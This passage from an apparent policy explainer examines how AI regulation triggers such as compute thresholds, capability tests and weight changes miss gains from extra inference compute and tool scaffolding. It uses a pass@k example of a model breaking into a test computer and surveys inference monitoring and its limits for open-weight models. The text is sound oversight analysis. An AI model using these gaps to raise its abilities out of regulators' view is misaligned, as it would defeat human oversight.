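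The point about cost still holds, but mainly for thorough tests for dangerous abilities. A standard set of automatically marked questions is much cheaper, and many developers already run one before release. A law could require a full assessment if a model exceeded either the compute threshold or a set score on such a test. The compute threshold would flag large models before they were finished, and the score would flag smaller ones that post-training had made unusually strong. Most start-ups would only have to run the inexpensive test.

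### When performance rises without any training

Even a perfect record of training would miss some improvements, because a model can become more capable without any change to its weights. *Beyond Training* describes two ways to do this. People can use more computation on each task, or they can add scaffolding that gives the model tools and memory.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a particular test computer on each attempt, and a program can tell whether it succeeded. By the pass@k formula, the chance of at least one success is about 63% with 100 attempts and over 99% with 500. The developer hasn't trained anything, so the training compute total, the loss and the weights are unchanged. Under SB 27, a model that has finished its waiting period could then receive ten times as much computation for each research task without starting another waiting period.

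| Trigger | When a report would be due | Does it register post-training? | Does it register more computation or better tools in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-testing on a calendar | Every few months | Yes, after a delay | If the testers use them |
| Separate post-training line | When later training passes the line | Only large amounts | No |
| Change of weights | When training stops | Yes, however small | No |
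| Pre-training loss | When the base model passes the limit | No | No |
| Capability test | When a result passes a set level | Yes, if the test draws out the ability | If the testers use them |
| Rule on the developer | At regular intervals | Yes, often only within a total | Partly, through figures on computing |

Evaluators can detect these improvements only if they give the model as much computation and the same tools as its users will have. A report should therefore include how many attempts the model made, how long it could reason and what software it used. When a developer raises those limits substantially, the old result no longer applies to the product, and the change could trigger a new report. This is practical for a model sold through the developer's own service, since the developer controls the limits.

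Other people's software is harder to cover because a customer can connect a model to new tools or send thousands of requests without telling the developer why. *Beyond Training* examines 20 ways of monitoring or controlling inference and finds that the technology behind 15 of them is already in commercial use. Cloud companies could, for instance, identify their largest customers and keep records of unusual use. But ordinary requests are far more numerous than training runs, and looking at their content intrudes more on users' privacy. The paper finds no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state running its own models.

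There are even fewer options for open-weight models, because fine-tuning can remove controls built into the model. The original developer can test with generous limits before publishing the weights, but it can't know what software others will write for the model two years later.
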